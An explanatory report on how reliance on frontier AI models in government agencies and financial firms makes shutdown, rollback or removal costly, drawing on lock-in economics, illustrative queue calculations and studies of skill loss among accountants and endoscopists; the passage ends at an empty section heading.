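# How dependence on AI in government and finance makes it hard to roll back

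## What it means to stop or roll back an AI system

Government agencies and financial firms now do part of their daily work with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a few companies supply. The company that supplies a model is its provider, and the agency or firm that uses it is the deployer. A deployer usually keeps the legal right to stop using a model, but that right may be of little practical use under operational dependence, the state in which an institution cannot deliver a service to an acceptable standard without the AI system. This dependence develops over time as the people who once did the work move on, engineers rebuild software and data around the model, and contracts and budgets come to rely on its continued use.

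An imaginary benefits office uses a model to sort its claims. The model reads each claim, moves urgent ones to the front, sends back those with missing papers and queues the rest for caseworkers. One evening, the minister orders the office to stop using the model. Claims still arrive the next morning, and the office needs another way to handle them.

The effect of stopping an AI system depends on whether there is a fallback, which is another way of delivering the service when the system is unavailable. A fallback can be people, simpler software or a different model. Suppose two benefits offices are ordered to stop using a model that sorts claims, and both comply equally fast. In the first office, caseworkers sorted claims by hand until last spring and most of them still work there, so work slows down and people grumble. In the second, the sorting team left two years ago and the case software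 cannot open a file without a score from the model. Claims keep arriving there but nobody can process them, and some of the people waiting are behind on the rent.

### Shutdown, rollback, grounding, removal

Stopping an AI system, in the broadest sense, means deliberately interrupting its use. There are several ways to do this, and each requires the deployer to do quite different things.

A shutdown switches the system off, so it no longer produces output or acts. This is the easy case, because someone only has to disable the accounts or cut the connection, but it doesn't settle who will sort the claims.

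A rollback returns the office to an earlier version of the model, or to the way people did the work before there was a model. An earlier version is usable only while the provider keeps it running and the office's own software still works with it. Returning to the manual process requires the office to still have staff who remember how to do the work.

Someone also has to notice that a rollback is needed and choose the right thing to go back to. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a lender whose applicants gradually change as it moves into a new group of customers. The credit model still scores every application on time and passes every availability check, but its scores become less and less accurate. Restoring an earlier version of the model would not help, because the problem comes from a change in the applicants rather than in the model. The lender needs a retrained model or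 underwriters who can still judge applications themselves.

Grounding a model means suspending every use of a shared model at once. The term comes from aviation, where regulators ground an aircraft type and every airline parks its planes of that type until investigators understand the fault. Grounding is harder on each deployer than a shutdown of its own, because an office that had planned to borrow staff from a neighbouring office will find that its neighbour has lost the model too. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms together.

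A removal permanently takes one supplier's model out of a workflow, usually by replacing it with another model. It requires a substitute and time to integrate it. For example, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in early 2026, they had six months to comply, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

A deployer may be able to do one of these and not another. An office that kept its clerks can roll back overnight, even if no other model is available. An office that dismissed its clerks but wrote its software to run on any of several models might be able to remove its current model within a week, but it could not return to manual sorting. "Can you turn it off?" is therefore a poor question to ask a deployer, because nearly everyone can truthfully answer yes.

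### Authority, capacity and feasibility

Stopping an AI system requires three things: authority, meaning that someone may lawfully order the stop; capacity, meaning that someone can technically carry it out; and feasibility, meaning that the institution can cope with the result. Any of these can be missing, as examples from British finance show.

Start with authority. UK regulators may directly oversee a technology supplier under a regime for critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but only once the Treasury has designated that supplier. In April 2026 it had not yet designated any. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee in the House of Commons, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) records. The Treasury has since named four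 companies, which Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, lists as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. If a serious fault turned up in a model from either company, the company could presumably cut off British banks within hours. The regulators would have no direct hold on it under this regime and would have to work through the banks. (Some banks will reach those models through a cloud company that is on the list, which muddies the picture a little.)

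Organizations that want to roll back an AI system tend to lack the capacity to do it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, run a forum called the AI Consortium. At its February 2026 meeting, members discussed how little control firms may have over the changes that outside vendors make to their products, often at short notice, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). A bank's risk committee can have the right to insist on last month's version of a model, but that version is stored on the vendor's machines, and the bank can't restore it if the vendor has retired it.

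Feasibility is the hardest to see from outside. UK financial regulators require each firm to set an impact tolerance for every important service, which is the most disruption to that service it may allow. A bank might screen payments with an outside model that its contract lets it drop and its engineers can disconnect in minutes, but the backlog of payments would then exceed the tolerance within hours. Shelby points out that a system can be accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen, and still be a single dependency that the firm cannot replace and has never practised operating without. He thinks firms fail to consider the two properties together partly because a model-risk team checks the model, an operational resilience team looks after the service, and the two teams rarely share a register.

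These problems also have different fixes. Parliament can create authority by passing a law, and a provider can agree to keep old versions running for longer. A bank that can't feasibly stop or roll back its system has to find, train and pay people, or build a second system, before it needs them.

### Four degrees of integration

How much a stop hurts depends largely on how deep the model sits in the work. Roughly, there are four degrees:

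1. An optional assistant. Staff may open it or ignore it, as with a drafting tool. The US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, was still trying out Claude, Anthropic's model, when the 2026 order came, and told FedScoop that stopping should not affect its functions.
2. A step in a workflow. Work passes through the model on its way to a person, as in the benefits office. When the model stops, work piles up at that point until someone takes the step over.
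3. A system that decides or acts. Its output takes effect without a person approving each case. After a stop, people have to make those decisions again, at whatever volume the machine had reached, and somebody has to find out what it had left half done.
4. A system whose predecessor the institution has dismantled. The old team, the old software or the old rules are gone, and there is nothing to roll back to.

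Assistant, workflow step and acting system describe what the model does, whereas dismantling concerns what has happened to the alternative and can occur at any level, so the four are not quite successive stages. A simple sorting step can be impossible to withdraw because the people who did the sorting have left. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) may act with great freedom and still be easy to drop if the people who used to do its job are still available. Regulators have so far asked about autonomy, which is only a rough guide to dependence.

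### How far finance has moved

The newest official figures on AI use in British finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, run with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and questions changed between editions, and that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

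DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives details on agents from the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire. Of these, 80% use agents to support decisions that people make, which corresponds to the assistant and the workflow step. Firms could give more than one answer, and 46% said their agents carry out actions within fixed rules. Another 22% have agents that need a person's approval only for certain actions, and 2% have agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. Many firms therefore have agents that act, mostly in the back office, where productivity and coding agents are the most common types. No more than 9% of firms use agents, or expect to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

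Firms also rated how much each system matters to them. About 7% of the systems they reported count as high-materiality, down from 16% in 2024, though their number rose, according to Wraight. Most likely, firms have added many small tools and a smaller number of important ones. Of the high-materiality systems, 53% now come from third parties, up from 35% two years earlier. This makes rollback harder, because a firm can keep an old copy of a model it built but usually cannot keep one of a model it rents. Among respondents, 24% reported deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for their own.

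Almost half of the firms surveyed reported ten or fewer AI systems. The ten heaviest users account for 43% of all the systems in the survey and 62% of the high-materiality ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Deep integration, where it exists, is therefore probably concentrated in a few large institutions.

Reported adoption rates also vary widely with the sample. A British government survey from early 2025 found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares this with roughly 75% in the regulators' 2024 survey, which covered larger firms. Worldwide, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of surveyed financial firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% were at an advanced stage.

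### How far government has moved

US federal agencies must report their AI "use cases" every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. For 2025, 56 agencies reported 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services had the most (447), followed by NASA (425) and Veterans Affairs (367). Government Executive gives a 2024 total of 1,757, which makes the rise 105%, while PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133, which makes it about 69%. The fastest growth in the year before was in generative AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that generative use cases at 11 agencies it examined rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

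Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 as "high-impact", a label for uses that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. Veterans Affairs alone has 215, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres. In April 2026 agencies had to bring certain high-impact uses into line with minimum risk practices or stop using them. FedScoop reported that around that time several agencies edited their inventories and in some cases removed the label. Whatever the reason, a system without the label is no longer subject to that requirement, so the figure of 445 should be read with caution.

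The total is also incomplete. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report their uses. Unless a use is high-impact, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they have many ordinary uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each one. Agencies also vary in how much they disclose. FedScoop found that the Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although about 100 engineers at the department were writing code with Anthropic's tools.

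In May 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced that 3.4 million government users had gained access to AI through its bulk deals, some of them priced at a dollar per agency. The procurement lawyer Michael Garland, writing for Federal News Network, points out that this is somewhat more than the estimated size of the entire federal workforce. The figure presumably counts some people twice, or includes people who are not on the payroll. It also counts only the logins on offer, so it does not show how many people use theirs, let alone need it.

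### Use and dependence

The same is true, though less obviously, of every adoption figure above. In the survey, a firm where three developers like using a coding agent counts as a firm with agents, and so does a firm whose fraud team could not work without one. Many of the people behind these figures could lose the tool tomorrow with only minor inconvenience. Counts can also understate dependence, since a single inventory entry may be the voice bot that answers a department's telephones.

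Measuring dependence would require asking each deployer how long the service could run without the model, what would take over, and when anyone last tested that fallback. Neither the federal inventories nor the published accounts of the British survey contain this information for AI models. The closest finding is about cloud computing. According to Lewis Silkin, firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested their plans for leaving.

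Some deployers could not answer these questions even about their own systems. According to emails that FedScoop saw, the Department of Health and Human Services switched off Claude department-wide as soon as the 2026 order came, and only afterwards told its divisions' chief information officers to work out what depended on Claude.

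## Why the cost of stopping rises with use

Switching off a model without first checking what depends on it costs little in the early weeks of a pilot, but can cost a great deal once staff, software and claimants all rely on the model. Economists and scholars of technology explained most of the reasons decades before frontier models existed, and a simple calculation shows how fast the cost can rise.

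### Easy to change while nobody knows enough

David Collingridge, who studied how societies steer technology, described the basic problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite this dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his work, which is more practical. Collingridge defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be a mistake. He called a technology insensitive to error if people can find and fix a mistake quickly and end up not much worse off than if they had chosen correctly. When the control cost couldn't be known in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs,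 because there would be less to write off.

For the imaginary benefits office, the remedy is to stop using the model, and the control cost is the effect on claimants and staff. In the first month of a pilot, stopping would have almost no effect because caseworkers still sort most claims by hand, but this is also when the office has seen the fewest of the model's mistakes. Two years later, it may have records of many mistakes but no team to sort claims by hand. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that by then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have also grown up around it.

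Some critics find Collingridge's split between early and late too simple, because people keep adjusting a technology as it develops and spreads. They have a point about AI, which an office can introduce for one type of claim at a time. But going gradually only helps if somebody checks at each step how hard the AI has become to change or remove, even though any single step may look harmless.

### How users become tied to what they use

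Two AI models may suit an office equally well before it buys one. After a year, the staff have learned the quirks of the model they use, and switching would mean new paperwork and testing. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) includes learning and transaction costs among the costs of switching, along with "artificial" ones that sellers impose, such as discounts for repeat purchases. In Klemperer's model, these costs can let competing suppliers profit as much as a cartel would, and the prospect of those later profits makes them compete hard for customers at the start. The dollar-per-agency deals that US agencies have received fit this pattern, although a supplier might have other reasons for wanting the government as a customer.

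A technology also becomes harder to abandon as other people adopt it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled a market in which every new user makes a technology more valuable to the next one. Technologies A and B compete, half the users naturally prefer each, and the users arrive in random order. If someone who prefers B values it at 10 more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value, then even the people who prefer B choose A once A happens to lead by more than 10 adopters. The lead then grows with every arrival. A subsidy of 2 for B would bring those people back when A leads by 11, but the subsidy would have to exceed 90 when A leads by 100. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that a market can lock in to an inferior technology and that ordinary taxes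 and subsidies will not easily shift it.

Arthur wrote about whole markets, but something similar probably happens inside one institution. The first team to use a model writes the guidance, connects the databases and gets the security approval, so that model is easier for the next team to adopt than any other.

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in, and it resembles the AI case. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) reports that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and that machines with more sensible layouts also sold well. Then teachers of the new touch-typing method used QWERTY. Employers bought the machines typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though better engineering was removing the jamming problem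 that had produced the layout. David attributed the lock-in to three causes: machines and skills had to match, the whole system became cheaper as more people joined it, and typists could not easily unlearn the layout.

He also noticed that converting machines was getting cheaper while retraining typists was getting more expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. An office that uses AI may likewise find that changing supplier gets cheaper while going back to people gets more expensive, so evidence about one cost is a poor guide to the other.

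David called his story "simply illustrative" and said it did not establish how much of the world works this way. Likewise, showing that lock-in can happen does not measure how large it is in a particular office.

### The value of keeping the old team for now

Dismissing the manual team saves money at once and is hard to undo. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a decision with the same structure, whether to build on land that nobody can later restore. They found that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible step. The French economist Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. Economists call this benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

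*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument in two periods. In an invented example for the benefits office, dismissing the team now saves 1 million dollars this year. By next year the office will know whether the model is reliable. There is an 80% chance that it is, in which case doing without the team is worth 10 million dollars from then on. If it isn't, doing without the team costs 30 million. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 million, so dismissing the team now appears to gain 3 million in total.

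If the office waits a year, however, it will dismiss the team only if the model has proved reliable. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 million dollars, 5 million more than acting now. In Fisher's terms, the option value is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the result of the choice that looks best on average beforehand. Here it is 8 − 2 = 6 million dollars, and the office gives up 1 million dollars of savings to get it.

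Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points to a further assumption: Arrow and Fisher supposed that the information would arrive whatever the decision-maker did. That is doubtful for AI, since an office learns how its model fails largely by using it. An office that postponed the model altogether might know little more a year later. But it can use the model and keep the team, and then it learns at full speed with a way back. The theory therefore makes a much stronger case for delaying the dismissals than for delaying the model. (The case is also strongest for all-or-nothing decisions. If the office can shrink its team a few people at a time, the best course is less clear.)

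### What a month without the model costs

A simple queue model with invented numbers illustrates what happens when it becomes harder to go back to working without AI. The model leaves out a great deal, including the backlog that many real services have before they stop using AI.

Claims arrive at a rate of L a day. With the AI system the office can handle u claims a day, slightly more than arrive. The fallback handles only m, which is fewer than arrive. If the office stops using the AI system for D days, the backlog at the end is

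B = (L − m) × D

When the system comes back, new claims keep arriving, so only the spare capacity, u − L, goes towards the backlog. Clearing it takes

T = B / (u − L)

The backlog climbs steadily from zero to B over D days, then falls steadily back to zero over T days. Its average size is therefore B/2, and the total delay is

B × (D + T) / 2

The unit is the case-day, meaning one case waiting for one day.

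Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 claims a day and can process 10,500 with AI. If both stop using AI for 30 days, one has enough staff to process 8,000 claims a day by hand, and the other has enough to process 4,000.

| | Well-staffed office | Thinly staffed office |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handled by hand each day | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Backlog after 30 days | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Time to clear the backlog | 120 days | 360 days |
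| Total delay | 4.5 million case-days | 35.1 million case-days |
| Average delay per affected claim | 3 days | 9 days |

Halving the manual capacity triples the backlog but multiplies the total delay by almost eight, because the larger backlog takes longer to clear and everyone who claims in the meantime joins the queue. The month-long stop delays 1.5 million claims by an average of three days in the well-staffed office, and 3.9 million by an average of nine days in the thinly staffed one, which takes nearly a year to recover.

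Spare capacity can greatly reduce the delay. If the thinly staffed office could use AI to handle 11,000 claims a day instead of 10,500, the total delay would fall from 35.1 million case-days to 18.9 million. But an institution that adopted AI to save money has little reason to pay for capacity it doesn't use on a normal day.

The usual reason for a low m is that experienced staff have left or lost practice. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) implies that skills return far more slowly than they are lost, though this result comes from a mathematical model, not from measurements of real workers. The fallback can also become inadequate because demand grows, even if no one leaves. Collingridge described a circle in energy planning in which planners build supply for the demand they expect, and consumers then use more because the supply is there. Suppose that faster decisions attract more claims, and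 the well-staffed office now receives 12,000 a day and can handle 12,500 with AI. Its staff can still do 8,000 a day by hand, as before, but a 30-day stop now causes 16.2 million case-days of delay.

### How sure does a manager have to be?

Suppose somebody reports that the AI system may be rejecting valid claims, but nobody knows yet whether this is true. If it is, leaving the system running will cause $50 million in harm. Stopping it for 30 days would prevent that harm, but delaying one case by one day costs $1.

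Stopping the system costs the well-staffed office $4.5 million whether or not the fault is real. Leaving it on has an expected cost of $50 million times the probability of a fault, so stopping is worthwhile if that probability is above 4.5/50, or 9%. Stopping costs the thinly staffed office $35.1 million, which raises the threshold to 35.1/50, or about 70%.

So if the evidence points to a 40% chance of a fault, the manager of the well-staffed office should stop the system and the manager of the thinly staffed office should leave it on. They have the same software, the same report and the same legal powers, and neither is being reckless. Dependence has raised the amount of evidence a sensible manager needs before stopping the system. Gathering more evidence also takes time, and if the fault is real, it harms claimants while the office investigates.

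If the fallback can handle fewer than about 2,800 claims a day, a 30-day stop costs more than $50 million, and the office shouldn't stop the system even if it is certain that the fault is real. It should instead put up with the fault while engineers try to repair the running system. The office still has the authority and the capacity to stop, but stopping is no longer feasible, which is the kind of dependence that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns about.

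These thresholds depend on some simplifications. The harm from a fault probably also grows with use, because more claims pass through the faulty system. If the harm in the thinly staffed office were three times as large, at 150 million dollars, its threshold would fall from 70% to 23%, which is still well above the other office's 9%. The model also leaves out the mistakes people make when they sort claims by hand, which make stopping less attractive in both offices.

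By contrast, pricing every day of delay at 1 dollar may make the gap between the two offices look smaller than it is. If the offices take claims in order of arrival, the longest delay is 6 days in the well-staffed office and 18 in the thinly staffed one. Many people can get through 6 days on savings or a loan from a relative, but after 18 days some of them will have missed the rent.

Shorter stops are much cheaper, because the total delay grows with the square of the duration. A 10-day stop costs the thinly staffed office 3.9 million dollars, a ninth of the cost of a 30-day stop, and lowers its threshold to about 8%. That assumes 10 days is long enough to find and fix the fault. Engineers who can diagnose a fault quickly may therefore be worth as much to an office as a large reserve of clerks.

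### What if another model can take over?

If the thinly staffed office could connect a different model of equal quality within two days, the total delay would be 156,000 case-days and its threshold would drop to about 0.3%, so losing its manual team would hardly matter. The possibility of such a quick switch is the most serious challenge to the argument that dependence makes stopping difficult, and some evidence supports it.

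Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering many models, commonly use several at once, and that some new models drew their demand from competing ones. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that firms that write their own software with AI can change AI suppliers more easily than firms can leave packaged business software, because several suppliers offer comparable models and the code remains portable. It also finds that lock-in probably deepens for firms that buy packaged software with the vendor's AI built in. Many public agencies presumably buy such software.

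OpenRouter's customers are a favourable sample because they have chosen a marketplace that makes switching easy. A benefits office that changes provider has to obtain approvals and adapt its case software. Switching may also mean retraining and re-evaluating models, rebuilding engineering workflows and retraining staff, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) says that MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, lowers switching costs, but that stored memory and each provider's own tool formats raise them. Leaving can therefore become harder even as the price of using a model falls.

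A substitute provider also needs enough computing capacity to take on new customers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, in July 2026. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), demand exceeded the company's capacity, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions. Customers could face the same problem if they all left a faulty model in the same week.

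An institution can probably ignore the 70% threshold for most faults in its first model if it has already tested a second model and reserved capacity on it, but not if it merely knows that other models exist. A second model doesn't help if it has the same fault, or if the order to stop covers AI systems in general. In those cases, m is again the number of claims that people can process.

### Urgent cases first

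An office under pressure would process urgent claims first. Suppose that one claim in ten is urgent and costs 5.50 dollars for each day of delay, while the others cost 50 cents. The average is still 1 dollar. About 1,000 urgent claims arrive each day, and even the thinly staffed office can process 4,000 claims a day by hand, so it could handle all the urgent ones on time and let only ordinary claims wait. The stop would then cost about 17.6 million dollars instead of 35.1 million, and the threshold would fall from 70% to 35%.

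But the office relied on the AI system to identify the urgent claims. Caseworkers who must open 10,000 files a day to find the 1,000 urgent ones may have little time left to process them. A crude rule written beforehand, such as moving every claim that mentions eviction to the front, would recover some of the benefit.

### When dependence is worth the price

An institution may also keep using a model simply because it is better. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once an AI system is cheaper than a person, after adjusting for risk, the cheapest arrangement never goes back to using that person as long as human costs and organisational constraints stay the same. The proof assumes negligible switching costs, so an office might keep its model for years even if it could leave for free. Its decision to stay would not be evidence of lock-in.

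The result no longer holds if the risk of the AI system rises, as it does when someone discovers a serious fault. Returning the work to people may then be the cheapest arrangement, but the office can do this only if it still has them. Assuming that switching costs are negligible means assuming that it does.

Whether it is worth paying to keep the caseworkers depends partly on how much delay costs claimants. In the queue model, cutting manual processing from 8,000 claims a day to 4,000 adds at most 30.6 million dollars to the cost of a suspected fault. If a fault is suspected once in ten years, that averages about 3 million dollars a year. If processing the other 4,000 claims takes 100 caseworkers who each cost 80,000 dollars a year, keeping them costs 8 million a year. On these numbers, the office is right to let them go and accept the dependence. But if a day of delay costs claimants 5 dollars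 instead of 1, the extra cost could reach 15 million a year, and keeping the caseworkers could be cheaper.

The answer depends on the monetary value assigned to each day a claimant waits. The office pays the 8 million in salaries, while claimants bear the losses from waiting, so an office that considers only its own budget will dismiss the caseworkers in both cases.

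## How staff and skills for the manual alternative disappear

An office can lose its manual fallback without deciding to, and before it dismisses anyone. In the imaginary benefits office, the model first takes over the routine claims, which are the easiest to automate. Caseworkers keep the unusual ones, such as claims that list two addresses or an employer that no longer exists. When a caseworker retires, the manager sees no backlog of routine claims and leaves the post empty. New recruits learn to handle exceptions and correct the model's output, but they never sort a whole morning's claims by themselves. When the benefit rules change, engineers update the software, but nobody updates the handbook for sorting claims by hand because nobody uses it.

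The office now has fewer caseworkers, and those who remain are worse at doing the task manually. These are separate losses, since an office can suffer either one without the other, and they take different amounts of time to repair.

### An accounting firm that went back to spreadsheets

The clearest real example is a Finnish firm that researchers call AccComp, which lost its skill in fixed-asset accounting even though many of its staff stayed. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened after the firm dropped a program that did the accounting for fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over several years. In Finland, the yearly amounts in a company's accounts can differ from those in its tax return, and someone has to track the difference. The program did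 this automatically and produced reports that looked just like the tax office's forms. It was conventional software, not a language model, and it rarely failed.

Managers dropped the program in 2015 because they wanted one standard system for the whole firm. The new system had no equivalent function, so the accountants went back to Excel. They had relied on the program for seven years, according to *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a longer study of the same firm, or for over a decade, according to the earlier paper. In November 2016, three experienced accountants told the researchers they were struggling to do the work by hand.

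Sue, who had long experience of fixed assets, was no longer sure how to do a task she once knew. With the program, she said, "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Amy and Mary had joined at about the time the program arrived and had never learned the details. Amy recalled not paying attention during training on new tax rules because the software would take care of them. The firm had appointed one accountant to keep everyone else's knowledge up to date, but that person disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

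The accountants also missed a step because they didn't know it existed. The old program had allocated certain depreciation differences to the assets automatically. The firm left this feature out of the new system as a luxury, and the accountants could not object because they had never had to do the allocation themselves. Nobody did it for two years, and the accountants noticed only when figures in the balance sheet did not match.

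AccComp had taken precautions that many offices would consider adequate. It had appointed an expert, provided training, and used a program with a help function that explained its calculations. The accountants rarely opened the help function. Although they were legally responsible for the reports, they sent them to the tax office without checking them closely, because the reports were always right. They might have stayed in better practice with a less reliable program, because they would have had to check its work.

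They did recover much of what they had lost. They studied the regulations, wrote new manuals, took courses and paid the program's vendor to help with the hardest cases. They could still open the old program, so they looked up past data and compared its figures with their own. A benefits office might not have these advantages. Its provider may have cut off the model completely, and a company that builds general-purpose models probably employs few people who can sort a benefits claim.

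The study covers one firm and relies on people's recollections of their own skills. Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems. The case shows convincingly how a firm can lose the ability to do a task without noticing, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Do experts get worse?

Medicine offers better measurements of skill loss. Doctors performing colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and are usually judged by the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. The date determined whether the software was on, so doctors used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in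 the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

Detection fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if the software caused the fall, three months were enough to affect very experienced people.

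There are good reasons to doubt that it did. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up appointments for more patients from the centres' waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination.

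Another of their results could support either explanation. With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. Either the doctors had got worse and the software made up about half the loss, or the patients had changed. The fall is also a fragile result because it depends heavily on the five female doctors, among whom it was 15.1 points. Among the 14 male doctors it was 2.9 points, which could easily be chance.

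*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections to the study. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

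A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. It measured the percentage of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its results are not directly comparable with the Polish study's.

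| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found clearly more polyps while they had the software, but it didn't teach them much that lasted. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but that remainder almost disappears once the researchers account for which doctor did each examination, since three of the doctors who found fewer polyps did very few examinations in the last phase.

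Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so the damage to skills may wear off after people stop using the tool. That would help in a long stop, but in the first weeks after an office switches off its model, its staff would be more like the Polish doctors because they had been using it until recently.

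The Norwegian result also offers limited reassurance. For experienced doctors, the data are consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. These doctors gained nothing measurable from the software while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in a medical journal, describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which covered more than 4,700 examinations over three years at one centre. Doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at it improved. However, the researchers included developers of the software, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

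On this evidence, experienced people probably keep most of a skill that they continue to use. Doctors who use colonoscopy software still perform the whole examination, because the software only draws attention to suspicious spots. A caseworker whose model sorts the claims gets no practice at sorting them, so AccComp is the closer comparison, although its evidence is weaker.

### People who learn the job with AI

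Newcomers have no earlier manual skills to fall back on. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin on 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they did not work significantly faster. The experiment assigned access at random, and the participants were learning an unfamiliar code library (*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 2026). The weakness in debugging matters most for a manual fallback, because people who take over from a machine have to find the errors it left.

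*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also reports that Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, after brief help from AI in mathematics and reading, people gave up sooner and did worse alone. These experiments do not show that the effect lasts, and Karny and colleagues (2024) found that people benefited from AI without any decline afterwards.

How people use AI may affect their skills more than how often they use it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked a simulated AI assistant for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker puzzlers may ask for more help, but in a statistical model that estimated each person's ability, later skill was more closely linked to how much people reasoned independently than to how often they asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also treats skill loss as a result of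 how people work with AI, and notes that assistants that hold back answers can prevent it. Earlier studies of such assistants had not shown that learners did better than they would have without AI.

A benefits office could ask trainees to sort each claim themselves before they see the model's answer, but this would use up the time the office bought the model to save.

Older research on office software is mixed too. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who used decision aids for years knew less about auditing. They also cite one in which staff lost no skill after their firm adopted a large business system. In government offices, greater use of IT was associated with higher demands on staff's technical and even social skills. Some researchers think workers lose knowledge of the task but gain knowledge of the system. This may be acceptable while the system is running, but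 knowing how to get good results from a model is of little use when it stops working.

### When the staff cuts come first

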